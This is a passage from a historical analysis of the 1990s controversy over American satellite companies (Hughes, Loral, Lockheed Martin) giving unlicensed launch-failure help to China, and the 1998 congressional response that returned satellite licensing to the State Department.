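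The changes to the rocket are well documented, but the claim about know-how is partly inference. Defense Department officials had Hughes's written reports but no record of the conversations, and they called their findings preliminary. Chinese officials later replied that satellite makers everywhere exchange simplified models for coupled loads analysis, and that such a model can't reveal how a satellite is built. That reply addresses concerns about satellite secrets, but the Defense Department was worried about the quality of China's rocket engineering.

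The most direct evidence of what was said comes from a CIA analyst who visited a Hughes factory in July 1995. A Hughes engineer told him that he had explained to the Chinese both the analysis he had done and the analysis they should be doing. The analyst recalled a "free-flow exchange" rather than the restricted talks the company had previously described to him. His account is secondhand, but the engineer spoke to him years before the affair became a scandal and had little reason then to exaggerate or conceal.

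Hughes knew that information about the rocket needed a State Department license. Its export control coordinator, Donald Leedle, told colleagues so in February 1995. On March 3, he and other employees met Gene Christiansen, a Commerce Department licensing officer, and Christiansen's supervisor. By Leedle's account, everyone agreed that any data that could improve the rocket had to go to State.

On April 28 Hughes showed Christiansen charts describing the fairing's weaknesses, and he said the company could give them to the Chinese. In August Hughes brought him its final report. The summary listed concerns about the strength of the rivets, the seam in the nose cap and the fairing's shape. On August 24 Christiansen cleared the report for release, writing that it contained no design or production data for the satellite or the rocket. He consulted neither State nor Defense. He later admitted this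 was a mistake and said he had assumed the fairing was part of the satellite. Defense, State, Commerce, the CIA and NASA all told House investigators that a fairing is part of the rocket.

William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 1998 that Hughes had written its analysis without the Chinese launch company. The Congressional Research Service compares this with the Defense Department's finding that Hughes and the Chinese had worked closely from February to August 1995, with meetings in China. The Defense Department's account is more convincing because Hughes's own report described its engineers working with the Chinese in Beijing.

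The government had another chance to stop the transfer besides Christiansen's approval. Mark Rochlin, a Defense Department monitor assigned to Motorola's launches, heard Chinese officials describe the investigation in Beijing that spring. In a May 31 memo, he wrote that the exchange had already exceeded Hughes's license and called for the government to enforce the license. His superiors received the memo nearly three months before Commerce cleared the final report. Rochlin retired days after writing it and did not know whether anyone acted.

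In public, the companies again shared the blame. A joint statement on July 23, 1995, gave two possible causes, one involving the fairing and the other the connection between the satellite and the rocket. That October, C. Michael Armstrong, who was still campaigning for Commerce licensing, went to Beijing and promised a general and the head of the state aerospace corporation that he would take personal responsibility for a "consolidated solution." Hughes would modify its connecting part, and China would strengthen the fairing.

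### Intelsat 708 and the insurers' demand

At about 3:00 a.m. on February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B tipped over before it cleared the launch tower. It flew almost parallel to the ground for 22 seconds, hit a hillside and exploded. China reported six deaths, while other estimates reached 100 or more. Intelsat, the international cooperative that owned the satellite on board, moved its two remaining Chinese launches to Europe's Ariane rocket.

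Chinese officials kept Loral's staff away from the wreckage until late that afternoon. When the company examined the debris in California, it found that the encryption boards, which protected the satellite from unauthorized commands, were missing. The National Security Agency saw no risk to other satellites. The boards had been close to the fuel tanks, so the explosion had most likely destroyed them. They also used a key unique to Intelsat 708, so even an intact board would not have let anyone send commands to another satellite.

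The insurers' next risk was Apstar-1A, a Hughes satellite due to launch within months on a different rocket, the Long March 3. Jacques Masson, who ran J&H Marsh & McLennan's Paris office, wrote on February 22 that without an international inquiry "we don't give them much chance of success." The French company Arianespace always set up an independent board after a failure, and the insurers expected the same of China. The Bermuda insurer ACE threatened to withdraw from the Apstar-1A policy.

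*The Role of Commercial Space Insurance in Technology Transfer to the PRC* recounts that the insurers disagreed about who should do the review. The French underwriters doubted that Loral, a satellite company, knew enough about rockets. They wanted retired specialists, and Masson identified three candidates from French aerospace companies. The German insurer Munich Re would accept Loral if Loral could show that its team had the right expertise. By April 2, China had not authorized anyone to approach the French candidates. About a week later, China Great Wall, the state launch company, asked a Loral executive to lead the review. The insurers had demanded an outside opinion but had not insisted that it come from Americans, so a panel of retired Europeans would probably have satisfied them without American engineers going to Beijing.

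### The guidance unit and the review committee

China Great Wall had already blamed the rocket's inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that tracks which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The unit's sensors sit on a platform inside nested frames, which small motors turn to keep the platform pointing in a steady direction as the rocket moves around it. If a frame stops responding, the guidance system can no longer track which way the rocket is pointing and can steer it into the ground.

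The Chinese investigators thought that a wire or solder joint serving the inner frame's motor had broken. Because the rocket had swerved three times, they supposed the connection had broken and reconnected repeatedly.

Loral's Wah Lim, a senior vice president and engineer, agreed to chair what he named the Independent Review Committee. He recruited four Loral colleagues, two Hughes engineers and one from the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retirees from General Dynamics, British Aerospace and Intelsat. The committee met in Palo Alto, California, from April 22 to 24, and in Beijing on April 30 and May 1. Four Chinese engineers attended the first meeting and 22 Chinese participants attended the second, according to the Congressional Research Service. During the Beijing visit, committee members also interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff with no American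 monitor present. They held their private discussions in a Beijing hotel, where Chinese intelligence was probably listening.

The committee members doubted the inner frame theory. The Chinese had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They had also dismissed as bad data a signal from another part, the follow-up frame, that stayed flat when it should have moved. The committee suggested that a single break with no reconnection was a simpler explanation, and that the break could be elsewhere in the unit. It recommended that China test the alternatives and simulate the whole flight.

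China Great Wall received the committee's report on May 10. About ten days later it stopped testing the inner frame and began testing the follow-up frame. By the end of June it had traced the failure to tiny gold-aluminum joints that had deteriorated in the amplifier powering the follow-up frame's motor. The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true fault. The timing supports that conclusion, but China had itself listed a break in the follow-up frame's circuit as a possible cause in March and later ruled it out. The committee revived this discarded explanation and told the Chinese how to test it.

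The committee produced more than 200 pages of material, including questions and answers from the meetings. Its report also recommended tighter quality control, tougher testing of electronic equipment, and backup parts wherever a single failure could destroy the rocket. This advice applied to rocket building in general and would have been useful even if China had found the bad joint by itself.

### The fax to Beijing

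Loral had ample warning that the review needed government approval. Two State Department licenses it received in January and February 1996 for other Chinese launches specifically prohibited discussing rocket failure analysis. On April 3, the company proposed to the department that its staff would neither comment nor ask questions during such reviews.

On April 11 a committee that oversaw security at Loral discussed Lim's new role. Stephen Bryen, an outside member, recommended that the State Department see any report before the Chinese did. The others agreed, but they assigned nobody to tell Lim. At the first Palo Alto meeting, Loral's technology control manager told the reviewers that they had no license. He thought they could still ask questions, discuss public information, and accept or reject China's conclusions. State's definition of a defense service was broader than he assumed, and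 the reviewers went beyond even what he thought was allowed.

Nick Yen, the committee's secretary, faxed a draft of the report to China Great Wall on May 7. On May 10 Loral's export control manager told him that the report could not leave the company without State Department approval. Yen faxed the final version to Beijing the same day, after Lim had signed the cover letter. Three days later Lim wrote to O'Connor, the insurance broker, that China would not receive the report until Loral had a license. Lim refused to speak to House investigators.

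The government learned of the report when Robert Kovac, a Defense Department export analyst, read in the trade newspaper *Space News* that Lim had faxed it to China. He called Loral's Washington office, and company representatives told him at a May 15 meeting that the Chinese did not have it. Loral's export control manager found out on May 20 that the Chinese had it. The State Department ordered Loral and Hughes to stop, which ended plans for a third meeting in June.

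On October 21 and 22, Chinese officials visited Loral to present their final findings. Commerce took control of the remaining satellites on the first day of the visit. Loral launched its next satellite on the Long March 3B, for a Philippine customer, in August 1997.

### Lockheed Martin's study of a Chinese motor

Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, ran into similar trouble without a launch failure. In 1994 it studied a Chinese kick motor for Asiasat-2, a satellite belonging to a Hong Kong company partly owned by the Chinese state. Martin Marietta had a Commerce Department license and submitted its 50-page assessment to the Defense Department, which blacked out all but five pages.

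By then, the State Department alleged, Lockheed Martin had sent ten unedited copies to the satellite's owner. Customs officials discovered them. State argued that even the edited version, which went to China Great Wall, amounted to unlicensed technical help. It also accused the company of identifying flaws in Chinese testing and confirming that some insulation was faulty. In April 2000 it charged the company with 30 violations. Lockheed Martin denied breaking the law, and China said it had developed the motor by itself.

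### What the companies said in their defense

In its public defense in May 1998, Loral said that the Chinese alone had investigated the failure and found a defective solder joint, which it called a "low-tech" matter, according to the Congressional Research Service. Loral said the review committee had merely agreed with them, at the insistence of insurers, without running tests or supplying test data. It added that it had told American officials about the review and had reported itself to the government in June 1996.

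It is true that the fault was a bad electrical joint and that Chinese engineers did all the testing. But the joint that failed was not the one they had first blamed, and the committee had disputed their conclusion. Yen had mentioned the review on April 23 at a briefing about the crash in the US Trade Representative's office, but Loral later conceded to the State Department that this did not amount to government consent. Loral also made its "voluntary" disclosure after the State Department had demanded one.

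Loral conceded that it had violated its own policies by sending the report to China before consulting the State Department. It said that its staff had acted in good faith, that any harm appeared to be minimal, and that its chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had no part in the matter.

Hughes defended itself mainly by citing official approval. It said that Commerce had cleared the Apstar-2 report and that a monitor had cleared its earlier advice on the fairing. It also told the State Department that its employees had made no unauthorized exports in the Intelsat 708 review, and its staff had reportedly urged Loral to get approval before sending documents to China. Hughes had more evidence for its defense than Loral did, because Christiansen had approved the report. But Hughes had already agreed, at a meeting with Christiansen, that he lacked the authority to approve data that would improve the rocket.

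Under oath, some Hughes employees resisted calling their suggestions improvements. Leedle said that "'improve' is a difficult word" and that the changes might prevent a failure. But Stephen Cunningham, who led the investigations, agreed that the changes Hughes suggested in 1993 would modify the fairing, that modifying it required a license, and that Hughes had not obtained one.

### Settlements without a trial

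The Defense Department's technology security office concluded in May 1997 that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious export control violation in the Intelsat 708 review. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September and later examined Apstar-2 as well. It had ended the investigation by January 2002 without prosecuting either company, leaving the State Department to seek civil penalties.

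The three settlements, as the Congressional Research Service reports them, were:

| Company | Year | Total | Paid as a fine | Spent on export compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2000 | $13 million | $8 million over four years | $5 million |
| Loral | 2002 | $20 million | $14 million | $6 million |
| Hughes and Boeing | 2003 | $32 million | $20 million over seven years | $12 million |

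Loral settled without admitting or denying the charges. Its fine was about 1 percent of its satellite subsidiary's $1.4 billion in annual sales. Loral had already spent $2 million of its share of the compliance money, and Hughes and Boeing had already spent $4 million of theirs.

In December 2002 the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing's satellite unit, which Boeing had bought from Hughes in 2000, with 123 violations connected with seven satellite projects, including Optus B2, Apstar-2 and Intelsat 708. One accusation was that when Hughes sought a license to employ an interpreter in 1996, it had not told State that he was the son of a Chinese general responsible for missiles and satellites. State also complained that Hughes and Boeing, unlike Loral, had failed to recognize how serious the violations were.

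When they settled in March 2003, the two companies expressed regret for not obtaining licenses. They also acknowledged that helping a launch operator "could aid in the development of missile system technology."

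## Did looser rules cause the transfers, and how much harm did they do?

Hughes, Loral and Martin Marietta gave the Chinese their advice before the fall of 1996, when President Clinton's decision to give the Commerce Department control of all commercial satellites took effect. Many critics in 1998 nonetheless connected the transfers with that decision. The partial shift of control to Commerce in 1992 matters more, because it contributed directly to the Apstar-2 case.

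### The cases by date

| Satellite | When the engineers helped | Who licensed the satellite | Defense Department monitors | Effect of looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optus B2 | 1993 | State | One apparently approved the advice | None apparent |
| Asiasat-2 | 1994 | Commerce, with the same safeguards as State | Approved the offer of help | Little |
| Apstar-2 | February to August 1995 | Commerce | Absent | Substantial |
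| Intelsat 708 | April and May 1996 | State | Absent from the failure review | None apparent |

Hughes gave its 1993 advice on the nose cone while holding a State Department license that barred such help. The 1992 transfer was not yet fully in force. John Holum, the acting under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that State had left the changes to its own list for the incoming Clinton administration, which approved them in July 1993.

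Apstar-2 is different, partly because of the missile sanctions the United States imposed on China in August 1993. That November, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999), Clinton decided that State could keep blocking the satellites on its list while Commerce could license those moved to its list in 1992. Commerce licensed Apstar-2 in February 1994, nine months before the sanctions ended. If the satellite had stayed on State's list, Hughes would probably have had to wait until November 1994 for a license, and China could hardly have launched it in January 1995.

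The 1992 change also mattered after the rocket exploded. The Commerce license did not require monitors, and Hughes found a Commerce official willing to clear its report. Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce, argued that the report contained only information that the original license already covered. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that Hughes had needed a State Department license even to meet the Chinese engineers. The difference between the two departments' controls therefore made it easier to give unlicensed help, although doing so was still illegal.

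A State license might not have prevented the help, since Hughes had already advised China without permission in 1993. But the 1993 advice consisted of a few slides about rivets and brackets, while the 1995 work lasted about six months and covered how China calculated stresses on the whole rocket. The lack of supervision may explain some of that difference.

Loral's review is evidence against looser rules having caused the transfers. The review committee met and reported between April 22 and May 10, 1996, more than five months before Commerce's new rule took effect. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates that change to November 5. Clinton had announced it in March, so Loral's staff may have expected more relaxed oversight, but the company was still negotiating with State over failure reviews in early April. The new rules would not have helped Loral anyway. Jan Lodal, a senior Defense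 Department official, testified that State kept control of technical assistance to Chinese launch companies, including launch failure analyses. On this point, the 1996 change clarified the rule that Commerce had misapplied in the Apstar-2 case.

In the Asiasat-2 case, China also got technical help with the full set of safeguards in place. It was the first launch that Commerce licensed, and Commerce attached the same conditions as State, as Schinasi reported in a 1999 GAO review. China's kick motor had failed in two of five tests, and Martin Marietta's engineers offered, with the monitors' approval, to evaluate it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they found inconsistencies in the Chinese data, explained why engineers should predict a motor's performance before testing it, and recommended better test procedures and insulation. The committee knew of no later failures of the motor.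 It said that any transfer that made Chinese launches more reliable was unacceptable, even under a license and with monitors present.

Commerce licensed the satellite in 13 of 20 Chinese launch campaigns and State in seven, according to Schinasi's count from the license records. That later count does not support Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, who argued at a May 1998 hearing that the choice of department had made no difference. He said that State had been the licensing agency for 17 of the 20 satellite projects that presidents had approved for China (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Benefits of Commercial Space Launch for Foreign ICBM and Satellite Programs*, 1999). Levin seems to have assumed that State licensed everything until 1996. He was right that presidents of both parties approved the exports under both systems, but the two departments supervised them differently.

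### Launches without monitors

A launch campaign is the series of technical meetings, shipments and preparations before a launch, and can last one to three years. Schinasi reviewed the 43 campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine that the two departments licensed between 1989 and February 1999. For eight of them, Commerce had not required monitors, a technology control plan, or explicit compliance with the safeguards agreement between the governments. Seven of the eight involved Chinese rockets.

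The gap came from several reasonable but incompatible assumptions. Commerce thought that making exporters pay for monitors amounted to charging a license fee, which the law prohibited. The Defense Department had no money set aside for monitoring, so it generally sent monitors only if the company paid. Defense and State officials reviewed the Commerce applications but did not ask for the missing conditions, because they expected each company to also need a State license for technical data, and State would add the conditions there. That happened in five other campaigns, but in these eight the companies decided that the Commerce license was enough.

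The agreement still applied in these cases, so China canceled none of its safeguards, but the United States had weakened its means of enforcing them. Hughes launched three satellites without monitors: Apstar-2 in January 1995, Apstar-1A in July 1996 and Chinasat-7 in August 1996. One other campaign ended before launch. Defense Department or Air Force staff attended the remaining four launches, in two cases because the company volunteered to pay.

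Monitors had a harder job at the meetings before a launch, where engineers exchange more information, than at the launch itself. Senator Jon Kyl said in July 1998 that nobody had monitored the technical exchanges before three other launches, of Optus B3, Echostar-1 and Chinastar-1. The companies disputed part of this. Hughes said monitors had attended every Optus B3 meeting, but the monitors doubted it, and the Defense Department's records were too incomplete to settle the question.

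Lodal told senators on June 18, 1998, that the Defense Department was "not aware of any transfer of technology" from the three unmonitored launches that had contributed to China's missiles or military satellites. David Tarbell, who directed its technology security office, said the same in July. Their statements are weak evidence that nothing happened, because Defense officials later told Schinasi that they did not know what had happened at unmonitored meetings they had not attended. Commerce also did not give the department the Apstar-2 documents until July, after Lodal had spoken. By December the department had concluded that Hughes's work after the Apstar-2 launch potentially contributed to China's missile capabilities.

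Monitoring was also weak. Al Coates, the Air Force officer whose signature appears on Hughes's 1993 fax sheet, monitored launches in China until he resigned in November 1998. He told Congress and the Justice Department that even supervised Hughes employees cared more about a successful launch than about security and often discussed sensitive information carelessly. He also said that his superiors did not respond when he reported security problems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hughes maintained that its security measures had prevented unauthorized transfers. Coates had a stake in the dispute, since investigators were asking whether he had approved Hughes's advice himself, but other evidence supports his description of a neglected program. Schinasi found that monitors did not routinely report to State or Commerce and may have given companies licensing advice they had no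 authority to give.

The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed successive administrations for giving the monitoring office too little money, staff and training. Even after monitors became a standard requirement, one technical meeting for Chinastar-1 in 1997 took place without any. The choice of licensing department explains the three unmonitored launches, but returning all satellite licensing to the State Department would not by itself have supplied enough trained monitors.

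### What the agencies concluded about Loral's review

Tarbell told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American policy was to transfer nothing that would improve China's missile-related capabilities. By that standard, any useful advice was a failure, however small its effect. Other officials judged the advice by how much it had changed the military threat, and they usually concluded that the change was small. Much of the disagreement over harm comes from these different standards.

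In June 1996 the CIA told the State Department that the report by Loral's review committee had revealed no significant missile technology and raised no proliferation concerns, but the CIA had considered only that report and only its relevance to ballistic missiles. In August the Defense Department saw a potential for moderate harm and listed 18 violations in the committee's exchanges with the Chinese. The Air Force's National Air Intelligence Center raised further concerns in a classified report in March 1997, and the State Department's intelligence bureau supported it.

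On May 16, 1997, the Defense Department's technology security office completed the assessment that led to the criminal investigation. Press accounts a year later said it had found that Loral and Hughes had significantly enhanced the guidance of China's nuclear missiles and that "United States national security has been harmed." The passages that became public in 1999 are more cautious. In them, the office said that the benefits were "likely to lead to improvements in the overall reliability" of China's rockets and missiles, particularly their guidance systems. A missile can become more reliable, meaning that it works as designed more often, without its warhead landing any closer to the target.

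An interagency team tried to reconcile these views in July 1998. It was most concerned that the Chinese had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, which could help them with any later missile or rocket. It also thought the Chinese might have found the faulty joint sooner because of the committee. But it did not consider the Long March 3B's guidance unit a likely choice for a future intercontinental missile. The intelligence agencies still disagreed afterward about whether China had used the information and how much it would matter if it had.

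Opinion within the CIA was also divided. Its analyst Ronald Pandolfi reportedly drafted an intelligence estimate in April 1996 on how Hughes might have improved China's missiles, and the agency reportedly did not approve it. The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned whether the administration's wish for good relations with China had influenced such judgments. Nobody has shown that it did, and a simpler explanation for the mild conclusion of the CIA's June 1996 review is that the review was narrow.

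### Small effects now, possible effects later

The Defense Department assessed the Apstar-2 investigation in December 1998 and concluded that the benefits to China's missile programs "did not likely alter the strategic military balance." The department still objected to the transfer because policy forbade even small improvements. It had only some of the documents that Hughes had given China, and it did not examine whether the Chinese military had used the information. The State Department was more worried, calling the lessons "inherently applicable" to missiles.

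Senior officers and officials also tended to describe the effect as limited. Franklin Miller of the Defense Department testified in September 1998 that satellite launches had not benefited China's current intercontinental missiles. He was discussing only authorized transfers and could not talk publicly about missiles still in development. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in October that any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally, not by any quantum leaps and bounds." He was more specific than most officials were in public, adding that the transfers had helped China solve a guidance problem in one missile sooner. He may have been referring to the Long March 3B's guidance unit.

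The Senate Intelligence Committee's May 1999 report, approved 16 to 1, is the most balanced official assessment. The committee found no evidence that American technology had reached China's deployed intercontinental missiles, most of which China had developed and fielded before the United States approved the first satellite exports. But it concluded that the transferred information enabled China to improve its future missiles, including shorter-range ones that could threaten American forces in Japan and Korea. It also worried that China might sell improved missiles to countries such as Iran and Pakistan.

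That conclusion rests partly on the committee's stated assumption that China would use any improvement to its rockets in its missiles wherever practicable. The shared factories and engineers make the assumption reasonable, but they don't show that China did so. The committee also believed that extensive help from other countries had probably mattered more to China's missile program than anything China learned from American satellite companies.

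The Cox Committee, the House select committee that published its findings later that month, was more severe. It concluded that Hughes and Loral had illegally transferred missile design information and know-how that improved the reliability of China's rockets and would be useful for future missiles. It considered the Long March 3B's guidance unit "among the systems capable of being adapted" for the DF-31, a mobile missile then in development. The interagency team had thought such an adaptation unlikely. The two judgments are compatible because the unit could be adaptable without being a good choice. The committee's own technical expert said that the unit would need to be made more rugged for use in a mobile missile, and that China would more likely use a better system if it had one.

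One of the most alarming early accusations about Motorola turned out to be unfounded. The company used a Chinese dispenser to release two Iridium telephone satellites from one rocket, and critics feared that the device would teach China to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target. In December 1996 the Air Force's intelligence center concluded that China could modify the dispenser for warheads but saw no evidence that it was doing so. The Cox Committee found that Chinese engineers had built the dispenser themselves to Motorola's specifications.

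Ordinary business may still have helped China. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that China could have developed such a dispenser before Motorola asked for one, but that Motorola's order led China to build one that worked in flight. Analysts disagreed about the dispenser's military value. China would have gained this kind of benefit, as well as income from launches, even if every engineer had obeyed the license. In August 1994, Defense Department officials worried that the launch income could support missiles for export. Defense Department official Michael Maloof warned in 1998 that the Chinese military was also using Hughes-built communications satellites for its own encrypted messages.

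### The critics of the Cox Committee

John Spratt, a Democratic member of the Cox Committee, joined its unanimous vote but thought parts of its report were exaggerated. He wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the transfers may have made China's rockets and missiles more reliable but had not improved their range, payload or accuracy. He also thought the losses the committee had investigated, including nuclear secrets, did not significantly shift the balance of power.

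Spratt directed most of his criticism at the chapters on nuclear espionage. Committee staff learned of stolen warhead designs in mid-October 1998, and the members heard testimony on the subject at only two hearings before they finished. *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, also dates the widening of the inquiry to that month. Spratt considered the investigation of Loral and Hughes much more thorough. The committee's general finding that China had harmed American security covers both subjects, so we can learn little from it about how much of the harm came from satellites.

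The same caution applies to the committee's best-known forecast, which covered China's whole missile program. The committee projected that China could deploy up to 100 intercontinental missiles by 2015 and, if it aggressively developed multiple warheads, more than 1,000 nuclear warheads on them. The Director of Central Intelligence had judged that China already had the technical ability to put multiple warheads on its existing missiles, though it had not done so.

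The space analyst John Pike objected that the Long March and the DF-5A faced different stresses. His objection is strongest for Hughes's advice about the nose cone, since a warhead does not need the wide fairing that protects a satellite. It is weaker for the method of calculating loads, which the Senate Intelligence Committee said applies equally to rockets and missiles. It hardly applies to the review committee's advice on quality control, because Chinese engineers could use better testing habits on any rocket or missile, although outsiders would find the benefit hard to trace.

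### What 28 successful launches can prove

Most of the assessments agreed that the most likely benefit was greater reliability, and China's launch record is a rough test of this. After the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and October 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If every launch has the same chance of failing, *p*, and one result does not affect the next, the chance of 28 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^28. That is about 1 percent if the failure rate is 15 percent, 5 percent if it is 10 percent, and 24 percent if it is 5 percent. So the run would have been surprising if one launch in ten was still failing, but not if the rate had fallen to one in twenty.

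The earlier loss rate was probably above 10 percent, at least for American satellites. Spratt wrote in 1999 that China had put 25 of 28 into orbit, a loss of about 11 percent. All three explosions came before the run began, so the loss rate up to then was higher. The comparison is imprecise because some rockets carried two satellites and the launches used several kinds of rocket. Starting the count just after China's troubles ended also makes the run look a little more remarkable than it was. Even so, the comparison suggests that Chinese rockets became more reliable.

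The calculation cannot show who improved the rockets, because the chance of a long run of successes is the same whether the improvement came from American advice, Chinese engineering or help from another country. The best evidence for American influence is a list of 44 corrective actions that China presented in April 1997, which addressed every recommendation of Loral's review committee. Only two of the 44 clearly matched items on a list from a year earlier, before the committee met. Loral denied that its participation led to any of the improvements. By April 1997 China had also found a different cause for the crash, which partly explains the longer list.

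The run also included government and military launches. The Long March 3A, 3B and 3C shared the guidance unit that the review committee examined, and the other rockets did not. Comparing the two groups of rockets would better test the committee's technical advice, though with so few launches even that might prove little. General advice on quality control could have helped both groups, but so could reforms that China would have made anyway after three expensive failures.

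Greater reliability would also have had a limited effect on the missiles China already had. The Cox Committee estimated that China had deployed about 20 DF-5A missiles. If better engineering had raised their reliability from 85 to 95 percent, China could have expected 19 to work instead of 17. Two more working missiles would matter to the cities they could reach, but China could have gained about as much by building a few more missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that such an improvement had occurred, and it expected that China's own progress and other countries' help would make any American contribution hard to measure later.

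## Why Congress took satellite licensing back in 1998

On February 18, 1998, President Clinton waived the Tiananmen sanctions so that Loral could export Chinasat-8, the satellite it had sold to China the year before. The Justice Department was investigating Loral's part in the 1996 launch failure review, and its prosecutors had warned the White House that a waiver could hurt their case. On April 4 the *New York Times* reported the investigation and the warning, and noted that Loral's chairman was a leading Democratic donor. By October Congress had passed a law returning satellite licensing to the State Department, and Clinton had signed it despite opposing that provision.

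### The Chinasat-8 waiver

Sandy Berger, by then the national security adviser, laid out the decision for Clinton in a February 12 memorandum. The State Department recommended the waiver, and the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency agreed. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's criminal division had warned that a waiver might seriously damage any case it later brought against Loral.

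The prosecutors worried about how a jury would see the case if the president had just allowed Loral to give China similar help. The two situations were legally different, because Loral had allegedly acted without a license and Chinasat-8 would have one. A defense lawyer could still have stressed the similarity. Neither Loral nor Hughes ever faced criminal charges, but nobody has shown that the waiver was the reason.

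The *Times* series won the 1999 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, and the Pulitzer website reprints several of the articles. In the first, a senior official defended the waiver, saying that the investigation had reached no conclusions and that Loral had handled its later launches properly. The government could also still penalize the company if it had broken the law. Loral said the new license forbade technology transfer in the strictest terms and required a separate license for any launch failure review.

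*Times* reporters later found a more serious weakness in the decision. A few months before the waiver, officials had circulated intelligence reports that the Chinese army was sending coded messages through American-made satellites owned by Hong Kong companies. The memorandum to Clinton did not mention these reports, and it advised him that he could answer critics by saying the sale would "not contribute to Chinese military capabilities." A White House official explained that this referred to launch technology, not the use of the satellite. But the buyer was a Chinese government ministry, so how China would use the satellite was at least as important.

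Critics sometimes overstated how much advice Clinton had rejected. *The China-Technology Transfer Handbook* (1998), a compilation of material for congressional investigators, summarizes one *Times* report as showing that the administration ignored warnings from both the Pentagon and the Justice Department. But according to Berger's memorandum, the Defense Department agreed to the waiver, although the department's technology security office had earlier concluded that Loral's review did harm.

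Loral never got to use its waiver. After the State Department regained control of satellite licensing, it delayed approval of the technical assistance agreement for Chinasat-8 and reportedly returned the application without action in January 2001.

### The donations

Bernard Schwartz, Loral's chairman, was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. He gave $275,000 between November 1995 and June 1996, a period that included Clinton's decision to move satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. Senator Arlen Specter later put Schwartz's gifts to the Democratic National Committee at $1.5 million. Schwartz had traveled to China in 1994 on a trade mission led by Ron Brown, the commerce secretary who later appealed to Clinton for control of satellite licensing.

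These facts gave investigators good reason to look into Schwartz, but they found little. In the summer of 1998 Charles LaBella, who led the Justice Department's campaign finance task force, wrote to Attorney General Janet Reno that the Schwartz matter "likely did not merit any investigation." The task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced the Chinasat-8 decision. LaBella still recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president, and he criticized his colleagues for investigating Schwartz but not Clinton. Reno refused, so no outside prosecutor reviewed the task force's conclusion.

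There were also ordinary reasons for the waiver. The State Department had recommended it, and presidents of both parties had issued 12 others since 1989. Clinton called his decision "pretty routine."

Separately, Johnny Chung, a Democratic fund-raiser who had pleaded guilty to campaign-related fraud, told investigators that much of the almost $100,000 he gave the Democrats in mid-1996 came from the Chinese army. He said he received the army's money through Liu Chaoying, a lieutenant colonel and an executive at the Hong Kong arm of China's state aerospace corporation. The Chinese embassy denied any involvement. Chung first met Liu in June 1996, three months after Clinton announced that satellite licensing would move to Commerce, so her money could not have prompted that decision.

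At a hearing on May 21, 1998, Senator Fred Thompson listed several "coincidences" that he wanted to examine later, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. One was that Wang Jun, the head of a Chinese state investment company, had attended a White House coffee on February 6, 1996, the day Clinton signed waivers for four satellites. Wang's company had a large stake in a Hong Kong satellite operator, but the *Times* reported that the four satellites were unrelated to the company's interests.

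The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated both the satellite exports and China's attempts to influence the 1996 elections. It kept the two subjects in separate parts of its May 1999 report because it found no evidence linking them. The House told the Cox Committee to investigate political contributions too, but that committee apparently did not concentrate on them.

When Congress changed the law, the public knew about the donations but not about LaBella's judgment of them. Specter discussed LaBella's memo at a hearing in May 2000, a year and a half after Clinton signed the act.

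### The House votes

On May 19, 1998, Newt Gingrich, by then Speaker of the House, announced that he wanted a select committee to investigate the affair. On May 20, without waiting for the committee, the House added four amendments on China to its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999. By that date, Congress had held only one of the 21 hearings on satellites and China that the Congressional Research Service lists between April 28 and September 17.

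| Sponsor | What the amendment would have done | Vote | What the final act did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd Spence | Urged the government to make no new agreements with China on space or missile technology | 417–4 | Advised against a blanket waiver for Chinese launches |
| Douglas Bereuter | Barred Americans from investigating failed Chinese launches | 414–7 | Required a license and monitors |
| Joel Hefley | Barred exports of missile equipment and technology to China | 412–6 | Required the president to certify that each export was harmless |
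| Duncan Hunter | Barred exports of American satellites to China | 364–54 | Dropped the ban |

All four sponsors were Republicans, but the margins show that most Democrats voted with them. Bereuter's amendment may have been less drastic than it seems. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Seeks to Halt Technology Transfers to China* (1998) describes it as barring Americans from taking part "without permission," and the State Department already required a license for such work.

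The return of licensing to the State Department was a separate provision. According to Lamb, the House approved it in a single package with dozens of others. The four recorded votes therefore reflected anger about exports to China, and members could learn little from them about which department should issue licenses.

On June 18 the House voted 409 to 10 to create the select committee. The committee had five Republicans, including Bereuter and the chairman, Christopher Cox of California, and four Democrats. Lamb thinks the earlier vote to ban satellite exports suggests that the committee's findings were "foreordained." The House had chosen a policy before its investigators began work, but that vote is weak evidence against the findings about Hughes and Loral. The four Democrats also voted for the committee's report, and those findings rested on the companies' own documents and on testimony.

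### The September conference

The Senate's version of the defense bill did not include the satellite restrictions. Senator Tim Hutchinson, an Arkansas Republican, tried twice to pass some. In June he proposed allowing waivers only for "vital" national security reasons, and in July he filed an amendment to a different defense bill to return satellite licensing to the State Department. Neither proposal came to a vote. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, had meanwhile formed a Republican task force on the affair, which favored a proposal by Jesse Helms of the Foreign Relations Committee to return licensing to State.

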